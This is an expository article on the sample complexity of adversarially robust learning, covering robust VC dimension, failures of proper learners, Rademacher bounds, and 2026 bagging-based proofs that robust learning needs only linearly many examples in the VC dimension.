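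For a class of N classifiers, Hoeffding's inequality shows that ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²) examples are enough. With ε = δ = 0.05, that is 738 examples for a single classifier and about 3,500 for a million classifiers. For an infinite class, the proof counts the ways its members can label the training points. For example, the infinitely many thresholds on a line can label n points in only n + 1 ways. More generally, by Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension V can label n points in at most (en/V)^V ways, where e ≈ 2.718 and n is at least V. This grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ, the number of all possible labellings. A refinement of this count gives the agnostic sample size of order V/ε².

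The argument depends on the number of error patterns, meaning the different sets of training examples that members of the class can get wrong. In ordinary learning there are as many error patterns as labellings of the training examples, because the true labels are fixed. In robust learning, the error pattern also depends on how the classifier labels all the other points in each U(x), which may contain infinitely many points.

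Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, therefore apply the VC dimension to the robust errors. Let V_rob be the largest number of labelled examples on which the class can produce every pattern of robust errors. They proved that RERM succeeds in the agnostic setting with order

(V_rob · log(V_rob/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples. If V_rob were always close to V, robustness would cost little. But Cullina and colleagues found a class with V = 1 for which V_rob is as large as one likes.

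The inputs are the points of a grid with whole-number coordinates. Each classifier labels one grid point plus and all others minus. No classifier labels two points plus, so V = 1. Suppose the grid is two-dimensional, r = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, and there are minus examples at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). A classifier with its plus point at (0, 0) has a robust error on both examples, because (0, 0) is within distance 1 of each. Moving the plus point to (0, 1) leaves an error only on the first example, moving it to (1, 0) leaves an error only on the second, and moving it to (1, 1) leaves no errors. All four error patterns occur, so V_rob is at least 2. In d dimensions the same construction gives V_rob ≥ d, while V stays at 1.

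A large V_rob doesn't by itself make learning hard. In the grid example, every classifier has a robust error on every plus example, so only the minus examples matter. Without any data, a learner can put its plus point at random in a huge region, where it will almost certainly be far from any likely input. Every proper learner fails only if the class contains no such easy choice.

### A class that no proper learner can learn

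Montasser and colleagues constructed such a class with V = 1. In a small version, the possible inputs are 0, 10 and 20, their true labels are all plus, and the radius is r = 1. The class contains three classifiers. Classifier A outputs plus everywhere except at 0.5, B everywhere except at 10.5, and C everywhere except at 20.5.

| Classifier | Neighbourhood of 0 | Neighbourhood of 10 | Neighbourhood of 20 |
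|---|---|---|---|
| A | error at 0.5 | correct | correct |
| B | correct | error at 10.5 | correct |
| C | correct | correct | error at 20.5 |

Suppose only two of the three inputs ever occur, each half the time, and the learner doesn't know which two. All three classifiers have zero standard error, but only the one whose mistake lies near the input that never occurs has zero robust error.

The learner sees one training example, the input 0. This rules out A, but B and C both fit the example and its whole neighbourhood. If the other input is 10, C is perfect and B has a robust error of 50%. If it is 20, the reverse is true. The learner can't tell from the example at 0 which case holds, so if it must return A, B or C, its average robust error is at least 25%.

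A second or third example would soon reveal the other input. To defeat a learner with m examples, Montasser and colleagues use 3m inputs with separate neighbourhoods. For every choice of m of these inputs, the class has a classifier that labels one point near each of them minus and all other points plus. No two classifiers share a minus point, so V stays at 1. Two points that the same classifier labels minus always get equal labels, and two points that different classifiers label minus are never both minus under one classifier. Either way, the pair cannot receive all four labellings.

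The distribution is uniform over 2m of the 3m inputs, so again one classifier is perfect. After m examples, the learner has seen at most m different inputs. Any classifier it returns has flaws near m inputs. At best, these are all inputs the learner hasn't seen, but each unseen input belongs to the distribution with probability at least 1/2. On average, the classifier therefore has flaws near at least m/2 of the 2m inputs that occur, so its average robust error is at least 1/4. For at least one such distribution, the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

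This class still depends on m, and a learner with enough data could learn it. The final step combines infinitely many such groups, one for each m, into a single class. Each classifier also outputs minus at the main inputs of every other group, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a classifier from the wrong group. The VC dimension of the combined class is still 1. For any number of examples, there is a group that requires more, so the sample complexity of proper robust learning is infinite. RERM does succeed on any one of these distributions once it has seen every input that occurs.

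The result applies to RERM and to any method that minimises a substitute loss over the class, as long as it returns a member. An improper learner can avoid the problem by returning a classifier outside the class. In the small version, it can return the majority vote of A, B and C, which predicts plus everywhere because at most one of them predicts minus at any point. This vote has zero robust error and requires no training data. In the large version, one example shows which group the data come from, and a majority vote of three classifiers from that group also has zero robust error.

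The neighbourhoods in this proof are ordinary balls of radius r, but the classifiers are wrong only at isolated points and are unlike any used in practice. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any interesting class of neural networks has a similar gap between proper and improper learners. Still, the theorem rules out a general proof that RERM works whenever V is finite.

### Half-spaces and finite neighbourhoods

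Cullina and colleagues proved that linear classifiers (half-spaces) in d dimensions have V_rob = V = d + 1 when the neighbourhoods are balls of any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. Schmidt and colleagues had posed this as an open question.

A half-space with weights w and offset b classifies the whole ball of radius r around x correctly when the signed distance from x to the boundary exceeds r. If w is scaled suitably, this distance equals y(w·x − b), which is linear in the d + 1 numbers w and b. The possible lists of distances for n examples therefore lie in a linear subspace of at most d + 1 dimensions. Subtracting r from each distance gives a list whose signs determine the error pattern. If n is greater than d + 1, some nonzero vector u is perpendicular to the subspace, and we can choose u so that its coordinates add up to zero or more. Every list of distances has dot product zero with u, so after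 subtracting r from each entry the dot product is at most zero. A list with the same signs as u would have a positive dot product with u, so that sign pattern never occurs. The class therefore cannot produce every error pattern on more than d + 1 examples.

This is consistent with the gaps in the previous section, which appear on distributions where ordinary learning is unusually easy. In the million-dimensional Gaussian example, 37 training examples were enough even for robust learning, while the worst-case guarantee for half-spaces requires at least a million. The worst case is equally bad with and without an attacker, but the number of examples needed can still differ greatly on easier distributions.

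Robustness can even make the class simpler. If the attacker can change some coordinates without limit, a robust half-space must give them zero weight, and each such coordinate lowers V_rob by one. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the class contains every classifier on an infinite set of inputs and every neighbourhood is the whole set. Although V is infinite, only "always plus" and "always minus" can be robust, and in the realizable setting one example is enough to choose between them.

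Uniform convergence also holds when each neighbourhood has at most k points. The training neighbourhoods then contain at most nk points in total, and by Sauer's lemma the class can label these in at most (enk/V)^V ways. The labels determine the robust errors, so the same bound applies to the number of error patterns, and V_rob is at most of order V log k. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) proved in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* that a single run of RERM needs about V log k/ε examples, ignoring other logarithmic factors. An earlier version of the work had k log k in place of log k, which for k = 1,000 is a factor of about 10,000 instead of 10 (with logarithms to base 2).

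Proper learners cannot in general avoid the factor log k, where k is the size of a neighbourhood. In the construction of Montasser and colleagues, every classifier needs its own minus points, so the neighbourhoods must be large. For a proper learner with 10 examples to fail, each neighbourhood must contain about 10 million of these points, and the base-2 logarithm of 10 million is about 23. Because k grows exponentially with the number of examples, the number of examples a proper learner needs grows like log k.

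Digital images have finite neighbourhoods, but log k is large for them. If each of 3072 pixel values can move up to 8 steps in either direction, it can take 17 values, so k is 17³⁰⁷² and log k is about 12,600. The guarantee then requires thousands of times more examples than the ordinary one, and the number required grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

### Rademacher complexity and the dimension of the input

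Bounds based on the VC dimension often say little about large networks, which may have more parameters than training examples. Rademacher complexity is a measure of richness that can take account of the size of the weights instead of their number. Give each training example zᵢ a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F of real-valued functions is

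Rad(F) = average over the signs of [ maximum over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ]

It measures how well some member of the class can match pure noise. A single function has complexity 0, since the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the training set has complexity 1. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

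true loss ≤ training loss + 2 Rad + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

where Rad is the complexity of the class of losses. The robust version of this bound replaces each loss by the largest loss in the neighbourhood. Rad usually falls like 1/√n, so doubling it means that the same guarantee needs four times as many examples.

For linear classifiers, the robust complexity has an extra term that can be calculated. An ℓ∞ attacker lowers the score y(w·x) by r‖w‖₁, as in the Gaussian model. The extra term is the product of r, the largest ‖w‖₁ in the class, and the average of the random signs, which is of size 1/√n. If the class limits the Euclidean length of w to W, the largest ‖w‖₁ is W√d, which occurs when all coordinates have equal magnitude. If it limits ‖w‖₁ itself to W, the extra term does not depend on the dimension d. Yin and colleagues proved that this term is unavoidable up to a constant factor, and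 that the robust complexity is never below the ordinary one.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to attackers limited in any ℓ_b norm. If the class limits the ℓ_a norm of w to W, the extra term is at most

(rW / 2√n) · max(d^(1 − 1/a − 1/b), 1)

and the robust complexity is at least this amount divided by √2. The dimension plays no part exactly when 1/a + 1/b ≥ 1.

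| Norm of the perturbation | Norm that limits the weights | Dimension factor | Value for d = 3072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | √d | 55 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | d | 3072 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | √d | 55 |

The practical advice for ℓ∞ perturbations is to penalise the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Yin and colleagues found in experiments on the MNIST digits that such a penalty could reduce the robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust error on new data and on the training set. The gap also grew with the input dimension.

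The extra term can be small relative to the ordinary complexity despite its factor of √d, because the ordinary complexity may contain the same factor. With an ℓ2 limit on the weights, the ordinary complexity is roughly W times the typical Euclidean length of an input, divided by √n. If the coordinates of an image are typically about 0.5 in size, that length is about 0.5√d. At r = 0.03 the extra term is at most 0.015·W√d/√n, which raises the complexity by only about 3 or 4%. The relative increase is large when inputs are short compared with r√d, for example when most of their coordinates are close to zero. This comparison keeps W fixed, but a classifier may need larger weights to reach the same loss under attack.

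For neural networks, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the robust complexity that contains r√(d/n), whereas a known upper bound on the ordinary complexity depends on the dimension d only logarithmically. The comparison is inexact because the ordinary bound places an additional limit on the weight matrices. For networks with one hidden layer of N units, Awasthi and colleagues proved an upper bound on the robust complexity with a factor of about √(dN). With d = 3072 and N = 100, this factor is about 1,050 once the constants in their theorem are included, so the guarantee requires about a million times more examples than it would without the factor. Awasthi and colleagues regard the dependence on N as a weakness of the bound and sketch a way to replace both d and N with quantities measured on the data.

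For networks, Yin and colleagues also give an upper bound with no explicit power of d, but it applies to a substitute loss that is always at least as large as the robust loss. If a network has a low substitute loss on the training set, the bound guarantees a low robust error on new data. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the bound doesn't limit the difference between robust training error and robust test error. The lower bounds on Rademacher complexity show that uniform convergence over the class is slow. They don't show that every learner needs more data, because a learner may generalise without uniform convergence.

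### The boosting learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues found such a learner in the same paper as the counterexample. It is improper and applies to every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of neighbourhoods. In the realizable setting, it works as follows.

1. It runs RERM on every subset of the training set that has a certain size, of order V. This gives a large but finite pool of classifiers, each of which is right on the whole neighbourhoods of the examples in its subset.
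2. It collects all points in all the training neighbourhoods. There may be infinitely many, but two points count as the same if every classifier in the pool treats them alike, being right at both or wrong at both. Only finitely many kinds of point remain.
3. It applies boosting, a method that builds a vote from weak classifiers. Each round gives more weight to the points that earlier classifiers got wrong and adds a classifier from the pool that errs on less than a third of the total weight. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every point.
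4. It thins the vote to a smaller number of classifiers that still has a correct majority at every point.

The third step needs a suitable classifier for every possible weighting. By ordinary learning theory, for any weighting there is a set of order V points such that every member of the class that labels them correctly errs on less than a third of the weight. Each of these points lies in the neighbourhood of some training example. RERM on those examples returns a classifier that is correct on their whole neighbourhoods, and therefore on these points, so the pool contains the classifier that boosting needs.

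The size of the final vote depends on the dual VC dimension V*, which swaps the roles of classifiers and inputs. It is the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every combination of labels occurs at some input. For thresholds that predict plus above some value, V* = 1, because whenever the lower of two thresholds predicts minus, the higher one does too, which rules out one of the four combinations. A random selection of order V* voters has nearly the same share of correct votes as the full vote at every input at once. This is uniform convergence again, but over inputs instead of classifiers, and it doesn't involve the robust errors.

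The vote is right on every training neighbourhood, but this alone doesn't guarantee a low robust error on new data. The proof uses sample compression. Each of the order V* voters comes from order V examples, so about V·V* training examples determine the whole vote. Suppose that a fixed rule can rebuild a classifier from s of the n examples, and that the classifier has no robust error on the training set. For any particular choice of s examples, the other n − s act as fresh test data. A classifier with robust error above ε passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−s), and there are at most nˢ choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error is therefore at most

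(s ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − s)

For s = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 9.3%. The argument counts choices of training examples, not patterns of robust errors, so it doesn't matter how large V_rob is. With s of order V·V*, the sample complexity is at most of order

(V·V* · log(V·V*/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

In the agnostic setting, the learner takes an extra step before boosting, which is to find the largest part of the training set that some member of the class can fit robustly. It then boosts on that part. The bound again grows with V·V*, up to logarithmic factors, but with ε² in place of ε.

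### Why the bound suggested an exponential cost

V* is modest for many classes. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, notes that it equals V for half-spaces and is polynomial in V for feed-forward networks of threshold units. But for some classes it reaches its maximum of 2^(V+1) − 1. For V = 10, V* can be 2,047 and the product V·V* about 20,000. For V = 20, the product can be about 42 million, whereas the ordinary bound grows in proportion to V.

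Montasser and colleagues described their result as showing that robust learning is possible with a sample complexity that is sometimes exponential in V, and *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) repeats this description. Other results made it plausible that robust learning does require more data than standard learning. Proper learners could fail with any amount of data, the Gaussian model had a proven gap, and networks showed large differences between robust training and test error.

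But an upper bound does not prove that so many examples are needed, and the known lower bound was much smaller. It grows with a robust version of the VC dimension that never exceeds V, so the true worst case could have been anywhere between V and an exponential in V. The factor V* came from the size of the compressed vote. Whether every class allows compression to order V examples was then a well-known open problem even in ordinary learning, and Montasser and colleagues suggested that progress on it might improve their bound. They asked in 2019 whether a linear bound was possible, and according to Hanneke and Shaeiri, the same three researchers conjectured in two later papers that it was. The 2026 proofs confirmed the conjecture without using compression.

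## The 2026 proofs that worst-case sample complexity does not rise

In 2025 the linear bound was still only a conjecture. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning With Tolerance*, described the sample complexity of the best known learners as exponential in V. In August 2026 Montasser proved that in the realizable setting order

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough, for every class of VC dimension V and every choice of neighbourhoods. Hanneke and Shaeiri found a different proof of the same bound independently and published it in September, together with an agnostic bound of order

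(V + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Both papers disclose that AI models helped develop the proofs. The two bounds match those for ordinary learning up to constant factors, so no bound of lower order is possible.

The bound no longer depends on the dual VC dimension V*, which can be exponential in V. Unlike the guarantee for a single run of RERM, it also doesn't depend on the size of the neighbourhoods. Ashtiani and colleagues had studied an easier problem, in which the learner only has to compete with classifiers that are robust at a slightly larger radius. Even for that problem, according to Montasser, the best earlier bound grew with the input dimension d, and the new theorem removes that dependence too.

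### A vote among classifiers that fail in different places

Both learners use bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains many classifiers on random parts of the training set and combines their predictions by vote. Larsen had already proved, in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, that bagging reaches the optimal rate in ordinary learning. In the robust version, RERM produces each classifier, and a separate vote decides the label at each point, including altered inputs.

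The two papers draw their random subsamples differently. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each training example with probability ½, so a subsample drawn from 1,000 examples usually has about 500. Montasser picks a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, then draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples.

The 2019 hypothesis class that no proper learner can learn shows why voting helps. Each of its classifiers may be wrong somewhere near a new input, but no two from the same group are wrong at the same point, so the others outvote each mistake. An attacker can defeat a single classifier by finding a point where it is wrong, but to defeat the vote he needs a point where at least half of the classifiers are wrong.

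Montasser proves that such points are rare in every class of finite VC dimension. Suppose first that the attacker must choose one altered version φ(x) of every input x before the learner draws its training set. Robustness then becomes an ordinary learning problem with test inputs φ(x) instead of x. RERM correctly classifies the whole neighbourhood of each training example, including that example's φ(x). By ordinary learning theory, its error at the points φ(x) is therefore on average at most of order V/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

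This holds for every φ, including the most harmful one, which maps each x to the point that RERM misclassifies for the largest share of possible training sets. That share is therefore small on average over fresh inputs. A vote among classifiers trained on many independent training sets fails at x only if the share reaches one half, which can happen for only a small fraction of inputs.

A real learner has only one training set and must resample it to make the others. The subsamples overlap, so RERM might return the same flawed classifier for most of them, and the vote would be no better than that classifier. The proof by Hanneke and Shaeiri rules this out with a counting argument. The classifier RERM returns for a subsample can only have flaws near examples that the subsample left out, and few subsamples leave out the same long list of examples.

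### The counting proof

Suppose some member of the class fits n training examples robustly. For each example, we build the vote from all 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets of the other examples and check whether it is right on the whole neighbourhood of the example left out. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the vote fails this check for at most 60V of the examples, whatever n is and however large the neighbourhoods are.

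This bounds the error on new data, because the vote is built without the removed example, so that example serves as a fresh test. On average over training sets, a vote built from n − 1 examples has a robust error of at most 60V/n.

Suppose, for instance, that V = 1 and the vote fails on q = 100 of the removed examples.

1. For each of these 100 examples, the vote is wrong at some point of the neighbourhood. Choose one such point zᵢ for each example i and call it the witness. The proof doesn't use the rest of the neighbourhood.
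2. Now run RERM on all 2ⁿ subsets of the full training set. Half of the subsets leave out example i. Their vote is wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of their classifiers are wrong there, which is a quarter of all the classifiers. The same is true of every witness, so the classifiers are wrong at 25 of the 100 witnesses on average, or more.
3. At least one classifier in 16 is therefore wrong at 20 or more witnesses. If the share were smaller, the average would be below 100 × 1/16 + 20 × 15/16 = 25.
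4. A class with V = 1 can label 100 given points in at most 101 ways, so there are at most 101 patterns of errors on the witnesses. Some pattern with at least 20 errors must then come from at least one subset in 16 × 101 = 1,616.
5. RERM is right on the whole neighbourhood of every example in its subset. If its classifier is wrong at zᵢ, the subset must have left out example i. All the subsets that produce the pattern in step 4 therefore left out the same 20 examples. But only one subset in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, leaves out 20 given examples.

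Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the vote cannot fail on 100 examples. For general V, Sauer's lemma limits the number of patterns to (eq/V)^V, and the same steps give

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/V)^V

The left side doubles with every five additional mistakes, while the right side grows only like a power of q. For V = 10 the two sides are:

| Mistakes q | Left side | Right side | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
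| 100 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | yes |
| 300 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | yes |
| 348 | 8.9 × 10²⁰ | 9.2 × 10²⁰ | yes |
| 400 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²¹ | no |
| 600 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 2.1 × 10²³ | no |

The vote can therefore make at most 348 mistakes when V = 10. The limit of 60V, here 600, is a round figure that holds for every V. With n = 100,000 examples, this limit guarantees an average robust error of at most 0.6%. If V* has its maximum value of 2,047, the 2019 compression bound exceeds 100% at this sample size even with all hidden constants set to 1, so it guarantees nothing. The class on which every proper learner fails has V = 1, so 6,000 examples are enough for an average robust error of 1%.

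Step 4 also avoids the difficulty with uniform convergence, which arises because each classifier may fail at a different point of the same neighbourhood. In the counting proof, the vote as a whole determines the witnesses, so they are the same for every classifier. Only the ordinary labels at q fixed points matter, and V limits how many ways the class can label those points.

The bound of 60V/n is an average over training sets. By Markov's inequality, it guarantees with 99% probability only that the error is below 100 times this average. To get a log(1/δ) term instead of a 1/δ factor, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a separate vote from the first t examples for each t from n/4 to n − 1 and take the majority of all these votes. Example t + 1 is a fresh test for the vote built from the first t, and the average of many such tests is rarely far from its expected value. Whenever the final majority is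 wrong at a point, at least half of the separate votes are wrong at the same point, so the final robust error is at most twice their average. Montasser draws t at random for the same purpose.

### When no member of the class is perfect

Let β be the lowest robust error of any classifier in the class. If β is above zero, RERM may misclassify some of the examples it was trained on, so an error at a witness no longer proves that the subset left out that example. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore compare errors on examples inside and outside the subsets. RERM makes no more errors inside than the best classifier in the class would. The Rademacher complexity of the class at the witnesses limits the difference between errors outside and inside, and this complexity depends on V and not on the size of the neighbourhoods.

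The learner changes too. A majority vote discards information about how close the vote was, so the learner keeps the share of classifiers that answer plus at each point. It uses the first two thirds of the data to compute these shares and the last third to choose the threshold above which the final classifier answers plus. Choosing a single threshold is an easy problem with a VC dimension of 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final classifier satisfies

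rob ≤ β + C · ( √(β(V + log(1/δ))/n) + (V + log(1/δ))/n )

where C is a constant that is the same for all classes, neighbourhoods and distributions. For β = 0 this is the realizable bound, and for larger β the square root dominates and gives the factor 1/ε². With V = 10, n = 10,000 and C = 1, and ignoring δ, the excess over β is 0.1% for β = 0, about 0.4% for β = 1% and about 1.5% for β = 20%. The learner doesn't need to know V or β.

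Montasser also derives an agnostic bound by boosting the realizable learner, as in the 2019 paper. The bound has an extra factor of log² n under the square root and doesn't improve when β is small.

### How many times the learner must run RERM

Running RERM on all 2ⁿ subsets is infeasible, but Montasser proves that running it on a random selection of order V* + log(1/δ) subsets is enough. With that many classifiers, the share of wrong votes in the selection is close to the share in the full vote at every point simultaneously. The selection could still get the majority wrong where the full vote is nearly tied, but Montasser also proves that few examples have such a point in their neighbourhood.

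The boosting learner of 2019 needed order nⱽ calls. Ignoring constants, that is 10³⁰ calls for n = 1,000 and V = 10, compared with at most a few thousand for bagging. Bagging's calls are also independent of one another, so they can run in parallel, while each round of boosting can start only after the previous one finishes.

V* can still be exponential in V, and Montasser proves that some classes need that many calls. For every V and every number of training examples n, there are classes with V* = 2^(V+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than V* calls can fail. For some distribution that a member of the class classifies with zero robust error, the learner's robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, so more data cannot make up for too few calls. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote among three ERM classifiers achieves the optimal rate for every class.

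The case V = 1, where V* = 3, shows how two calls can be too few. At every point that matters, the class has a correct label, and at most one classifier gives the other label. Suppose RERM has returned classifiers 1 and 2. The class is built so that there is a point a where only classifier 1 is wrong and a point b where only classifier 2 is wrong:

| | Point a (correct label plus) | Point b (correct label minus) |
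|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | minus | minus |
| Classifier 2 | plus | plus |
| Every other classifier | plus | minus |

Classifiers 1 and 2 each give both points the same label, so the learner cannot use them to tell which point is a and which is b. The construction repeats this ambiguity across many separate blocks of points and scrambles each block independently. A fresh input usually comes from a block with no training data, where the learner is wrong about half the time whatever labels it gives the two points. RERM also almost never returns the perfect classifier, because so many others in the class fit the training data.

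Adding a third classifier solves the problem: at most one classifier is wrong at any point, so any three different classifiers have a correct majority everywhere. For general V, up to 2ⱽ − 1 classifiers can be wrong at the same point, so it takes 2^(V+1) − 1 different classifiers to guarantee a correct majority.

The lower bound applies to learners that can access the class only through RERM. A learner that knows more about the class might need fewer calls. For half-spaces, V* is d + 1, so the learner doesn't need exponentially many calls. But each call is a hard optimisation problem in general, and with neural networks it would require a full run of adversarial training.

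### Why the Gaussian gap remains

The lower bound that Schmidt and colleagues proved for two Gaussian classes applies to every learner, including those that predict by vote, but it is still consistent with the 2026 theorems.

Linear classifiers in d dimensions have V = d + 1, so the worst-case bound is of order d/ε examples for both standard and robust learning. Both take far fewer examples in the Gaussian model. In the million-dimensional example, robustness raises the number of examples needed for 1% error from one to 37, while the worst-case bound is about 100 million, ignoring its constant factor.

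The following table compares how many examples linear classifiers need, leaving out constants, logarithms and δ. The second row gives Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result for well-separated classes that only one linear boundary separates robustly.

| Data | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian classes, error 1% | 1 | √d |
| Separated classes with one robust boundary | 1/ε | d/ε |
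| Worst distribution for each kind of learning | d/ε | d/ε |

The 2026 theorems compare the two entries in the last row, and the data-model results compare entries in the rows above. Montasser and colleagues made the same distinction in 2019, when they set aside the Gaussian result because it concerned specific distributions.

The worst-case theorem limits the gap between robust and ordinary sample complexity on any one distribution. If some linear classifier has zero robust error, robust learning needs at most order d/ε examples. The ratio of robust to ordinary sample complexity is therefore at most about d/ε divided by the number of examples ordinary learning needs on that distribution. The separated classes in the second row reach this limit, up to constants.

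For half-spaces, the 2018 bound of Cullina and colleagues already matched the sample complexity of ordinary learning up to a logarithmic factor. The new theorems matter most for classes where the VC dimension of the robust errors exceeds V.

Gaussian classes overlap, so no classifier has exactly zero robust error. The realizable theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, but the agnostic bound does. In the million-dimensional example, the best linear classifier's robust error is so close to zero that the bound's square-root term is negligible. The remaining term is of order d/n, as in the realizable case.

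### Proper learners, single networks and the choice of class

The failure of proper learners is unaffected, because a vote usually lies outside the class. For classes in which proper robust learning is possible, Hanneke and Shaeiri give a bound that depends on the projection number κ. This is the smallest whole number, at least 2, with the following property: for any list of classifiers from the class, some member agrees with the majority of the list wherever fewer than a share 1/κ of the list dissents. For thresholds on a line κ is 2, because the majority vote of thresholds is again a threshold. A proper learner then needs at most order

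(κ · V · log κ + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples. The learner builds the same collection of RERM classifiers, but returns a member of the class that stays close to their majority. Earlier work had a factor κ² instead of κ, and only for ordinary learning. In the class that defeats all proper learners κ is infinite.

The theorems also do not cover a neural network from a single run of adversarial training. The counting proof requires every classifier to be right at every point around each example in its subset, whereas adversarial training only searches for points the network misclassifies and can miss some. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose testing whether a vote among adversarially trained networks reduces the robust generalisation gap, but they report no experiments. They also note that a vote resembles a single larger model, but do not prove that the two are equivalent.

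Even for an exact vote, the guarantee is too loose to be useful for large networks. If V is a million and there are 50,000 training images, 60V/n is 1,200, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ordinary VC bounds are also too loose at this scale, so the theorems cannot explain why networks trained on such data sets often reach a low standard error but a high robust error. Real images could produce this gap for the same reason the Gaussian model does, which is that the data are easy for ordinary learning.

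The bounds also hold for every neighbourhood, so a particular combination of class and neighbourhood may need far fewer examples. In 2022 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proposed a complexity measure that would give the exact number for each combination. The new theorems show that a related measure of theirs is at most a constant multiple of V, but Hanneke and Shaeiri list the original proposal as an open problem.

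Finally, the guarantee is relative to the best member of the class. If that member has a robust error of 60%, a learner that comes within one percentage point of it may still have a robust error of 61%. A class of networks may be too small to contain a robust classifier, even when the data are well separated. Enlarging the class can lower β, but it also raises V.

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, consider the class of all classifiers that are robust in their sense. In d dimensions, one can choose exponentially many points in d that all lie far apart. A robust classifier can label these points in any way, since each label can extend over a whole neighbourhood. If the inputs are uniformly distributed over the points, a learner can only guess the labels of those it hasn't seen, so it needs exponentially many examples. Ordinary learning is just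 as hard here, because V is exponential in d.

Lange and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Their paper, from November 2026, is about running time, which the worst-case theorems on sample complexity do not address. They consider all classifiers f whose probability of inconsistency inc(f) is at most Kr at every ℓ2 radius r, for some constant K. K is a fixed number for half-spaces and at most of order d^(1/4) for arbitrary convex sets. Their algorithm finds a classifier whose standard error is within ε of the best in this class and whose own inconsistency at radius r is at most of order Kr.

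The algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels and adds one extra coordinate, which stands for the distance to the decision boundary. A condition on the polynomial's slopes ensures that moving along the extra coordinate gives upper and lower limits on its values in the surrounding ball. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to search the ball for the worst point, which is NP-hard for polynomials. When Kr is at most of order ε, it takes time

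d^(K²/ε²)

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This matches the known lower bound for a broad family of algorithms that solve the same problem without any robustness requirement. For Gaussian inputs and small radii, robustness therefore adds little to the known running time, although that time is still impractical for small ε.

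## How the answer changes with the definition of robustness

The 2026 bounds apply to the usual definition of robustness, in which every point of U(x) must receive the label of x. Other definitions change which errors count or which classifier the learner has to match, and this can change how many examples the learner needs. The six inputs from the first section, here equally likely, illustrate the differences. Inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the label minus, and 5, 6 and 7 have the label plus. The class contains all thresholds, which label an input plus if it is at least some value t. Under the usual definition, only thresholds with t between 3 and 4 classify all six inputs robustly at radius r = 1, and none do at r = 2.

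### Giving every neighbour its own true label

Suppose a function c gives the true label of every possible input, including inputs that never occur naturally. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the robust error of a classifier f is

Pr[ f(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x) ]

The usual definition instead compares f(z) with the label of x. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) calls this definition constant-in-the-ball and notes that theorists have studied the exact version much less.

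In the example, suppose the true label changes from minus to plus at 2.4. At r = 1 the learner must find t = 2.4 exactly, because any other threshold disagrees with c somewhere within distance 1 of the input 2. If the true label changes at 3.2 instead, any t between 3 and 4 works. The training data look the same in both cases because no input falls between 2 and 5. No single threshold is right for both, so more examples don't help. A training example gives the learner the label of a whole neighbourhood under the usual definition, but under the exact definition it gives the label of only one point, and the learner has to infer the other labels in the neighbourhood from what it knows about the class.

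Gourdeau proved that if inputs are strings of d bits and the attacker can flip just one of them, only trivial classes are learnable for every distribution. Any other class contains two classifiers that agree on one string and disagree on another. If we turn the first string into the second by flipping one bit at a time, some flip must take the classifiers from agreement to disagreement. Suppose the distribution puts all its probability on the string just before that flip. Both classifiers then fit any amount of training data, but they give different labels to a string one flip away, so the learner can only guess its true label.

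Such a distribution is contrived, but the exact definition can require many examples on ordinary ones too. A monotone conjunction labels a bit string plus exactly when every bit in some fixed set is 1. Gourdeau proved that learning these conjunctions under this definition from uniformly random strings takes at least order 2^r examples, where r is the number of bits the attacker may flip.

Let r = 10 and let the unknown list contain 10 bits. A random string has a 1 in all ten places with probability 1/1,024, so 100 training examples are probably all minus and give almost no information about the list. But the attacker can set all ten bits to 1 in any string. Suppose two lists with no bits in common are equally plausible. From almost every input, the attacker can reach a string that is plus under one list and minus under the other, so any label the classifier gives that string is wrong under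 one of the lists. With 100 examples, every learner has a robust error of at least 41%, averaged over the two lists. If r and the length of the list both grow by one, the learner needs twice as many examples to see a plus.

Under the usual definition, the same task is trivial. A classifier that labels every string minus has a robust error of about 0.1%, because only one string in 1,024 has the label plus. The same classifier has a robust error of 100% under the exact definition.

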